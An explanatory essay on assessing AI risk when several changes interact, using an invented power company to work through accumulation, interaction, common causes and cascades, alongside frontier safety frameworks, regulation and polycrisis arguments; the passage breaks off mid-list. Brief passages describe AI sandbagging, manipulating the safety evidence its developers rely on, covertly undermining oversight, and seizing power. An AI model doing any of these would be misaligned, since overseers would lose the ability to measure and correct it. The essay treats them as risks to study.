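# Assessing AI risk when many changes happen at once and interact

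## How AI risk is assessed one change at a time, and what a joint assessment adds

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is, so that someone can decide whether to accept the risk. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do much of this work today, and they mostly assess one model or one type of danger at a time. But institutions that use AI usually face several changes at once. A bank, for example, can get a new model, a new supplier and a smaller staff within the same few months. Separate assessments don't show whether changes that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together.

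Changes that each pass a risk assessment can together exceed the acceptable limit, sometimes simply because their risks add up. Take an invented electricity company that faces four changes in one year: attackers gain access to AI models that find software flaws, the company puts an AI assistant into its control room, it moves its alarm monitoring onto the same outside provider's model, and a third of its experienced operators retire. Suppose, for illustration, that each change carries a 1% chance of causing a serious blackout that year and the board tolerates 2%, so each change passes on its own. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one such blackout is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, so the board has unknowingly accepted nearly twice its limit.

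A "change" can be a new capability, a deployment, a dependency or a social condition, and the company has one of each. A joint transition is a set of large changes that overlap in time and affect the same people or systems. A joint assessment estimates the risk from all of these changes together, including their effects on one another.

### How a frontier developer assesses a model

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers published safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions and found that they share a basic structure. Each framework defines capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. It also commits the developer to test whether a model has reached a threshold and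 specifies what happens if it has.

In practice, the developer lists the domains in which a model might do catastrophic harm, tests the model in each, and compares the results with that domain's threshold. If the model has reached a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. The developer then decides whether to release the model. This order is close to the one that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws from general risk-management standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation.

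Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, still listed it as current on December 2. It covers four domains:

- known chemical and biological weapons;
- novel chemical and biological weapons;
- misaligned AI, meaning systems that act on goals their developers did not intend, in settings where they could commit serious sabotage;
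- automated research and development.

Each domain has its own threshold and safeguards. For known weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use them. The safeguards for such a model include classifiers that filter out dangerous requests and answers, controls on who gets exemptions, and protection against theft of the model. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on the remaining risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

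The most recent of these, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers each threat in a separate chapter. A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the ratings side by side. The rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known weapons worsened after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had outgrown the best task-based tests.

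OpenAI follows much the same routine. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, the company writes a threat model for each area, sets measurable thresholds at two levels, High and Critical, and holds back a very capable model until it has built sufficient safeguards. In September 2026, a model called Astra became the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that new monitoring was adding about 20% in computing overhead.

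Safeguards now also apply before release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided them by stage, with sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against misuse once the public does. Developers can also withhold a model from the public. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was because safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

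### Where the domains already touch

Newer risk assessments can cover more than one model at a time. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model that the company has publicly deployed, and some internal ones. In its policy, the company also promises an "overall risk assessment" in addition to the assessment of each threat, but the promise is one sentence long and comes with no rule for combining several ratings into one.

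A rule would matter less if the domains were unrelated. Anthropic notes that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. It also warns that a misaligned system inside an AI company might manipulate the evidence that the company uses to judge safety. Faster research would bring models to the weapons thresholds sooner, and manipulated evidence would make assessments in every domain unreliable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists two similar capabilities as still under study. They are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards. Both do little harm by themselves but make other dangers harder to measure or contain.

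Anthropic's policy counts its automated-research threshold as met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The next day it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. That seems right, and it is awkward for any procedure that assesses only the current model, because a series of models can cross a threshold even if each model in it falls short.

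### What the law requires

European and American lawmakers have built on developers' own safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to maintain a safety and security framework and to send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days, as Zhu explains. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices align with the EU Code and the California act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also calls for published frameworks, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

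Duties to publish, update and submit to audit don't require a developer to weigh its risk domains together, or to consider its model alongside another company's, unless the developer has put that in its framework. Signatories to the EU Code are expected to judge a model's overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately, but they still assess only one model at a time. They are not expected to assess what happens at a power company that adopts the model in the same year as three other changes.

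The AI Act, the EU law behind the Code, uses the term "systemic risk", which suggests a focus on combinations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act interprets the term too narrowly. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On this reading, a danger is systemic only if it is specific to frontier models, although ordinary models can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination. The definition covers a huge model that few institutions depend on, but may miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure.

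Hacker and colleagues draw their main comparison with finance, where the term "systemic risk" is much older. There, it means the breakdown of a whole system rather than its parts, often through a chain of losses from one institution to the next. Finance researchers therefore study how the parts affect one another more than how strong each one is. Following this approach, Hacker and colleagues propose four levels of analysis: a single model that many institutions use, several models that fail together, models built into large platforms, and models built into institutions such as courts or banks.

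The paper's narrow point is persuasive. The assistant in the electricity company's control room might be a modest model, far below any compute threshold, and still be the one that matters most for the grid. But a wider definition has drawbacks. The same paper reviews critics who find "systemic risk" already too vague to measure, and others who warn that computer scientists, lawyers and risk engineers can model it in incompatible ways, with no principled way to settle on one account. A count of training operations is crude, but a regulator can check it. A wider definition would also leave an assessor without a method, because the harms it would cover come about in different ways.

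### Accumulation, interaction, common cause and cascade

Accumulation is growth in total risk as many separate risks add up without affecting one another. The 3.9% at the electricity company is an example. The safety frameworks may be another. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. These shares may be imprecise, because an AI system did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently. Still, a reader who judged each revision alone could find every one minor and miss the overall weakening.

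To assess how risks accumulate, somebody has to put them into a common unit, keep the whole list and add them up. This is hard in a large organisation. Zhu cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which specialisation kept every part of the organisation from seeing the sum of its own deviations.

When changes interact, the effect of one depends on whether another is present, and adding up their separate effects cannot reveal this. Suppose (the numbers are again illustrative) that the company's yearly chance of a serious blackout is 1% in normal times, 2% with the AI assistant alone, 2% with the retirements alone, and 6% with both. The assistant adds one percentage point while the experienced operators are there to catch its mistakes, and four points once they have gone. An assessor needs estimates for all four conditions, including the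 one with both changes, to see this difference. With four changes there are sixteen possible conditions, and separate assessments cover only the normal state and each change alone, which is five of them. The assessor also needs a null model, which is a stated rule for what the combined effect would be if the changes did not interact.

Common-cause failure is the failure of several components or safeguards from one shared cause. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in a hundred. If they fail independently, both will miss about one attack in ten thousand. But if a tenth of each filter's misses come from a flaw in the model they both run on, both will miss about eleven in ten thousand. Testing safeguards separately can therefore give accurate failure rates for each but badly underestimate how often they fail together. Ziosi and colleagues mention "no single failure shall cause loss of life"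 as a typical safety goal. A design can appear to meet this goal and still kill someone when two failures have the same cause. To find such causes, the assessor traces suppliers, software, data and assumptions back to any that the components share.

Assumptions belong on that list because a risk assessment can itself have a common-cause failure. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's August report, describes how the company divides misalignment risk into types and estimates each type by multiplying several terms. Many of the arguments that a term is low rely on the absence of observed misbehaviour. These arguments work only if the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If that assumption is wrong, several terms rise at once, and their product is no longer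 small.

A cascade is a sequence in which one failure causes others in connected parts or systems. Hacker and colleagues recall the 1930s, when the failure of local banks set off others across the financial system. At the electricity company, a blackout might knock out the mobile network that repair crews use, which prolongs the blackout and drains a hospital's backup batteries. Assessing a cascade requires a map of what depends on what and an estimate of how long each part can keep working after something it depends on fails. A barrier between two parts can stop a cascade, but it does not protect against a common cause, such as a shared flaw that disables both parts at once.

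All of these can happen in one bad week, and an assessor may have to use several methods on the same event. Keeping the labels separate matters because the wrong method leaves an assessor falsely reassured. For example, the company could carefully add up its four risks and never notice that its alarm monitor and control-room assistant run on the same model.

### Borrowed methods and the order of work

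Most of the methods come from fields that faced the problem earlier. Ecologists study stressors, factors such as drought or pollution that push a living system outside its normal range. They expose organisms to stressors singly and in combination, then compare the combined result with what the single effects predicted. Infrastructure engineers study failures that spread through networks, and shared causes that can disable backup equipment that looks independent. Ziosi and colleagues find that system safety and reliability engineering is still applied to frontier AI only to a limited extent. The methods will not transfer in full, partly because an ecologist can fill dozens of tanks with pond water and vary one thing at a time, while a country has only one electricity grid. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety arguments like those used in other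 safety-critical industries, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

Before any of this is worth the expense, there has to be some reason to think that AI harms will make one another worse, and people disagree about that. An assessor who goes ahead then takes these steps:

1. Choose the changes, the period and the baseline, which is the state of the world against which to measure marginal risk, the risk that a change adds.
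2. Find the few combinations, out of all the possible ones, that deserve study.
3. State what the separate effects would predict for each combination.
4. Look at how such predictions fared when ecologists combined stressors.
5. Test the AI changes together where a test is possible.
6. Search for causes and dependencies that the changes share.
7. Trace how a failure in one system could spread to another.
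8. Compare the load, and the order and pace at which it arrives, with response capacity: the people, time, money and institutions available to notice and handle problems.
9. Decide which changes to allow, in what order and under what conditions.

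## Whether AI harms will make one another worse: the arguments and the doubts

Working out how changes affect one another is the expensive part of a joint assessment. Adding up risks and looking for shared suppliers usually costs less, and is worth doing even if no AI harm ever worsens another. Studying interactions is worth the money only if harmful ones are common or severe enough to change a decision. Most people who argue about whether AI harms worsen one another are thinking of whole societies, and often of the end of civilisation, so an electricity company has to adapt their arguments to its own smaller scale before using them.

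### The polycrisis argument

Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, before the current debate about AI, to describe how the planet's problems had become entangled. In the 2010s Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used it for Europe's simultaneous migration, financial and Brexit crises. It spread widely after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Critics objected that crises had coincided before and needed no new word. Researchers who defend the term reserve it for crises that trigger or worsen one another, so that together they do different and usually greater harm than they would separately.

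In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) asks whether AI could bring about a crisis of this kind. A threat model is a systematic account of one way AI might lead to catastrophe. In the most familiar one, AI systems seek power and take it from humans. Bales describes a different route, which rests on four assumptions. No single actor dominates the world. Change speeds up, but people can still engage with it, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents become common, but none is insatiable, like the imagined machine that conquers the world to make paperclips. AI also becomes more capable and moves to the centre of the economy, the military and research. Bales does not defend these assumptions, so the argument covers only futures that start out this way.

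The argument consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause harm in several ways that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
- INTERACTION: these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the combined harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

HARMS is the easiest to support. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lower wages and unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. He cites WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, to suggest the scale of a cyberattack. Bales finished writing in February 2025 and judged language models' hacking abilities to be rudimentary. That judgment is out of date now that OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity.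 The words "natural and useful" exclude arbitrary divisions, such as counting Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as two harms. An assessor who divides changes that finely will find interactions everywhere.

Bales supports INTERACTION with a general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's ability to respond to problems of any kind. Bales could instead have gone through the harms pair by pair. For example, cyberattacks might leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, and people alienated by inequality might fall for disinformation more easily.

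AI harms could make one another worse in four ways. First, the social contract could break down. Bales draws on Peter Turchin and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that rising inequality makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who see no way in turn against the existing elite, and the unrest weakens the state. Second, fighting AI-enabled attacks takes people and money away from other problems, much as Covid at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. A run of disasters can also wear down a community's resilience. Third, elites may fail to act because their wealth protects them. An accident that shuts a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one. Fourth, disinformation can leave people unable to agree on what the problem is or what to do about it.

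This mechanism is powerful because the harms need no special connection with each other. A cyberattack unrelated to job losses can still do more damage because job losses have weakened the state. The electricity company has a small version of this problem, since almost any other trouble is harder to handle after its experienced operators retire. But an assessor can infer only the direction of the effect from this mechanism. Its size depends on how much slack the responders have, which the assessor would have to measure.

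CATASTROPHE is the most speculative of the claims. Bales describes three routes to it. Power could become so concentrated that a few states or companies hold it permanently. Competition could push people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until those systems shape society in pursuit of narrow interests or crude targets such as GDP. Or AI systems could seize power from a society that has already given much of it away and reacts slowly. A board planning for the next year can ignore all three routes, because INTERACTION matters to it even if the worst outcome is a long blackout.

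Bales argues only that this threat model is plausible enough to explore, and gives no probability. Bales compares the approach to NASA's planning for failed missions, which concentrates on failures plausible enough to prepare for, whether or not they are likely. The paper deliberately leaves out interactions that would reduce harm, because its subject is futures in which things go badly wrong. That is a fair way to build a threat model, but an assessor who wants to know what usually happens also needs to count the cases in which one change offsets the harm from another. Bales accepts that a full evaluation of the model would have to consider AI's benefits too.

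### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) starts from how failures spread through connected systems and contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. By "accumulative" she means that the disruptions amplify one another as well as add up, and that the collapse itself is a cascade.

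She illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

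All of these details are invented, and they show only that the steps fit together. The scenario also includes a threshold, which Bales's argument does not need. If harm grows smoothly as response capacity shrinks, each incident should do a little more damage than the last, and somebody may notice the trend. If the system copes until it suddenly fails, a year without serious incidents is little evidence of how much margin is left. An electricity company that has had no serious blackout since its operators retired could be in either position.

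Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her account. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that disruption spreads, but it gives little reason to think that societies would fail to recover. The second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many small effects. She answers that recognising the complexity lets people design better monitoring, and that simulations could refine the hypothesis. But she leaves open which early warning signals would show that a threshold is near, so researchers still have to work out what to monitor.

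### When combined risk exceeds the sum

Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They examine how AI could contribute to human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of human control, and insist that every step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Discussing compound failure, they argue that the combined risk need not exceed the sum of the individual risks.

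Their reason is a basic rule of probability. Let Lᵢ be the loss in area i, with all losses in the same unit, over the same period and without double counting. Then

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

where E means the expected, or average, value. The rule holds whether or not the losses are independent, so harms that tend to strike together do not for that reason have a higher expected total.

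Suppose the electricity company faces two possible accidents, each with a 1% yearly chance and a cost of $100 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year whether the accidents are independent or always happen together. But the chance of suffering both in one year is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always happen together. That difference matters a great deal to a company that could survive one such accident but not two, even though assessing the accidents separately gives the right expected loss.

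The sum is wrong when one change alters the loss from another, as the operators' retirement does with the assistant's mistakes. Sienicki and Sienicki list this as one of four things that separate assessments can miss. The others are shared causes of several failures, overlapping harms, and the failure of a safeguard that several areas rely on. Overlap can make the sum too high. If two faults would each black out the same city on the same night, the city has one blackout, but adding the two losses counts it twice.

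They also observe that some interactions help institutions absorb a disruption, and they do not show that compound failure is more likely than a single, direct disaster. This position is weaker than Bales's INTERACTION claim and easier to defend. It still justifies checking for the four omissions, but it gives an assessor no reason to expect the worst outcome from every combination.

### Better defences, stronger states and lessons from accidents

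The abilities that make AI dangerous can also help people contain its harms. Bales names several such effects before setting them aside: AI might help cyber defenders more than attackers, it might increase state capacity if governments build it into infrastructure and public institutions, and a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that also reduces other risks.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe an encouraging precedent for defence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, yet they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have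 deeper access to the systems they test. If AI models follow the same pattern, the electricity company can use them to find its own flaws before attackers do.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect this to go smoothly. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. Kapoor and Narayanan count power grids, hospitals and schools among the systems that still lack adequate defences. Companies also need staff to fix the flaws they find. A company with enough technical staff may benefit when flaw-finding models become available, while one that has just lost many of its experienced people may only learn how exposed it is. The same pair of changes can therefore reduce risk in one company and increase it in another.

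The hope for stronger states faces a similar difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they also describe an American state weakened by veto points and procedures that have built up over decades. AI could conceivably help with that. Bales adds, however, that AI could strengthen some states and weaken others, and that a strong state with AI surveillance can itself be one of the harms.

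The history of accidents partly supports the optimists. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, but argue that this record proves institutions can improve, not that they will improve enough or in time. Joint transitions also make it harder to learn from accidents. If the electricity company has a blackout after four changes in one year, its investigators may struggle to say which change, or which pair of changes, the new rules should address.

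### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

The changes may not arrive together. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson, 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as on track, with work still to do. Before a new capability affects the economy, people have to build products with it, reorganise work around them and satisfy regulators. If that takes years, fewer changes will overlap, and institutions can recover from one before the next arrives.

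The essay argued that adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of its examples was the health-software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make institutions wary of complex models.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Another study found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that many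 people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

These figures are about two years old, and they measure different things. The share of doctors who use a chatbot is a poor measure of how many decisions depend on it. But any amount of unofficial use is a problem for an assessor. If operators at the electricity company start asking a chatbot about confusing alarms, a joint assessment that lists only approved deployments will miss that change.

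Kapoor and Narayanan also exclude misuse from their argument that slow adoption will make AI's effects on jobs gradual. An attacker, they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. Slow adoption can therefore make some combinations worse. If criminals start using a new model within days but a power company needs a year to approve it, the company faces attacks before it can use the model to defend itself.

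A slow response can still be adequate. Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a new behaviour, and that a deployer can wait until further controls are ready. The electricity company can postpone deploying its assistant, but it can't control what attackers do.

### What opposition and conflict would change

People may also resist these harms. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh's scenario and a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. He argues that both include only positive feedback, in which each harm reinforces the next, and leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a response that slows it down. As a result, he says, they describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

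Jedlička finds this hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ. The European Union's social protections might soften the effect of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment directly. A single worldwide decline into collapse therefore seems less likely than countries following several different paths.

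The charge against Kasirzadeh is partly unfair. Her diagram of accumulative risk has a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and she writes in a note that negative feedback may contain a process until it crosses a critical threshold. But resistance in her account tends to make matters worse. For example, citizens object to surveillance, and governments respond with more of it. Bales likewise treats unrest only as something that weakens the state. Neither explains when opposition would stop a harmful deployment and when it would add to the disorder, so a narrower version of the criticism holds.

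Jedlička concedes that the conflict may be violent, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. The machine-breakers' direct impact was also often short-lived. Opposition widens the range of possible futures, which is a good reason to distrust any single scenario, but the critique does not show that it makes the future safer. At the electricity company, opposition could reduce the risk or add to it. The operators' union might refuse to work with the assistant until the company trains enough people to supervise it, or it might call a strike during a week of storms.

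### Observations that would favour each side

An assessor can decide whether to study a combination of changes before anyone settles the dispute. Suppose the study costs $200,000 and a serious blackout costs $500 million. The study pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance of preventing a blackout. Odds of that size are easy to believe when there is a specific link between two changes, such as an assistant whose errors only experienced operators would catch, but much harder to believe when the only reason for the study is a general feeling that crises compound.

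Ecologists have counted how often natural stressors amplify one another, but there is no comparable count for AI harms. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring smaller things: how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once detected, and how often essential services recover after a specified disruption. Comparing these rates in periods with one change and periods with several would help test Bales's claim that harms weaken the response to other harms. The comparison would have to allow for false alarms and for cases where nobody can tell whether the intervention made a difference.

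| What to watch | Would suggest that harms amplify one another | Would suggest that harms offset one another |
|---|---|---|
| Response to several problems at once | Detection and repair take much longer than for one problem | Times hold steady, or improve with AI tools |
| Software flaws that AI models find | Attackers exploit them before hospitals and power companies install fixes | Those organisations find and fix them first |
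| The aftermath of an AI accident | Agencies neglect other hazards while they deal with it | New rules reduce other risks as well |
| Adoption in high-stakes work | Staff rely on AI before their institution has checked it | Institutions assess one change before the next arrives |
| Public opposition | Unrest drains the agencies that handle emergencies | Protest or bargaining wins safeguards |

No single event should be treated as strong evidence for either side. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They found this strange, although it favoured their own view, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product release could change their minds.

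## Choosing the changes, the period and the baseline

A developer starts from its model and asks what harm the model could do. In a joint assessment, the assessor starts instead from the system to be protected and lists the changes that will reach it within a stated period, whoever makes them. The assessor also has to pick a baseline against which to measure any rise in risk. These choices can decide the result. A company can appear to stay within a risk limit that it actually exceeds if it leaves an inconvenient change off its list, or if it only ever compares this month with last month.

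### The electricity company's list

The invented electricity company wants to protect the power supply of its two million customers. Its board defines a serious blackout as one that leaves at least 200,000 of them without power for six hours or more. (All figures for the company are illustrative.) Without this definition, the security team would count intrusions, control-room staff would count overloads, and nobody could compare the two counts.

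The company's risk register has the four entries already described: attackers with flaw-finding models, the control-room assistant, the alarm monitoring and the retirements. An assessor who reviews it with the power supply in mind makes three corrections. First, the assistant, an agent that advises on dispatch (which power stations run and how much each produces), shares a model and a contract with the alarm monitor, so the assessor enters the two as a single change. Second, the company has decided not to replace the retiring operators, partly because it expects the agent to do some of their work. The assessor therefore records the retirements as a staff cut, which the board could still reverse. Third, the assessor adds a 300-megawatt data centre that a technology company is building nearby, which the register left out because nobody at the electricity company had thought of a new customer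 as an AI risk.

| Change | Who controls it | When it arrives | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent for dispatch advice, with alarm monitoring on the same model | The company, though the provider can update the model | March | How operators run the grid and notice faults |
| A third fewer experienced control-room operators | The company | Complete by June | Who catches mistakes and restores power |
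| Large data-centre load | The technology company, on agreed connection terms | September | Spare generating capacity and sudden swings in demand |
| More AI-assisted intrusion attempts | Attackers | All year | How often someone tries to break in |

The assessment runs from January to December. If it stopped in August, it would miss the data centre and the only months when all four changes overlap. If it ran for ten years, the assessor would have to describe models that nobody has built. A change belongs on the list if its effects are still unfolding during the period, even if it arrived earlier. For example, the list includes an agent that the company installed last November and that operators are still learning to use, but software they have used for five years is part of the baseline.

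### How far the list should reach

Environmental regulators have argued about this for half a century. The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Under regulations from 1978, an agency considering a dam, for example, had to add the dam's effects to those of "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", including private ones, because actions that are minor individually can be significant together. In a 1997 handbook, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the process, advised agencies to set the boundary of the analysis around the affected resource, such as a river basin or a fish population, instead of around the project.

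The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment uses a test that is easier to check. The report on a project must cover how the project's effects combine with those of "existing and/or approved projects". The EU's Habitats Directive also requires an assessment of any plan or project likely to affect a protected wildlife site significantly, alone or in combination with other plans or projects.

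Both tests would cover the data centre once it has its permits. Only the American one could cover the attackers, because attacks don't go through an approval process. But people could dispute whether each future change is "reasonably foreseeable", and the company needs a rule that its staff can apply. It could list another organisation's change once that organisation has signed a contract, applied for a permit or announced a date, and list attackers' changes when incident reports show a trend.

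Assessment has failed in practice by exempting projects that are small individually but harmful together. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had exempted some types of project, including peat extraction, from assessment if they were below a certain size. Small projects were wearing away the bogs. The Court reasoned that if a state ignores cumulative effects, every project of a type can escape assessment, even when the projects together do significant harm. Capability thresholds for AI have the same weakness if each model in a series falls just below the threshold.

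In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court complained that American environmental assessments had grown too long. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, and the justices ruled that the regulator did not have to study the drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the January rule that abolished the 1978 regulations and all later versions, cites the Court's complaint that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking "ever more time" and writing ever longer statements. Someone assessing AI risk could easily make the same mistake of studying too much, because almost anything that happens in a year affects a power grid somehow.

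Since then, American rules have moved quickly towards assessing one project at a time. In February, the Department of the Interior rescinded over 80% of its regulations under the Act, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). The department maintains that this does not change the scope of what its bureaus must consider. WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026) explains that the department wants any cumulative analysis to focus on the incremental change from the proposed action, which is close to what AI developers call marginal risk. The department's handbook, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, says bureaus may leave out other projects that are separate in time or place, or that a third party would have to start. Under that rule, the electricity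 company could leave both the data centre and the attackers out of its assessment.

Another bill in the U.S. Congress, the SPEED Act, would replace this permission with a prohibition on agencies considering effects that relate to "separate existing or potential future projects". The House passed it in 2025. President Trump signed a different permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on December 3, 2026. It sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews and makes certain large computing customers pay for the transmission built for them, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). While the Senate was debating the package, Jones (2026) reported in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* that critics warned shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny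 of environmental harm.

### Why the model alone is too small a unit

Two of the company's four changes are not AI models, and the dispatch agent is a model with a lot attached to it. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (June 2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research organisation, examine what such attachments can do. They point out that developers and regulators mostly treat a model's abilities as a product of its training. They then describe three ways in which abilities can grow after training without any improvement in the underlying model.

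- **Inference gain** comes from letting a model do more computation on each question. With one such technique, a small open model called Qwen3-4B performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
- **Systems gain** comes from the tools and software around a model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw that defenders did not yet know about.
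- **Asset gain** comes from data, expertise or hardware that the developer and its testers did not have. Specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

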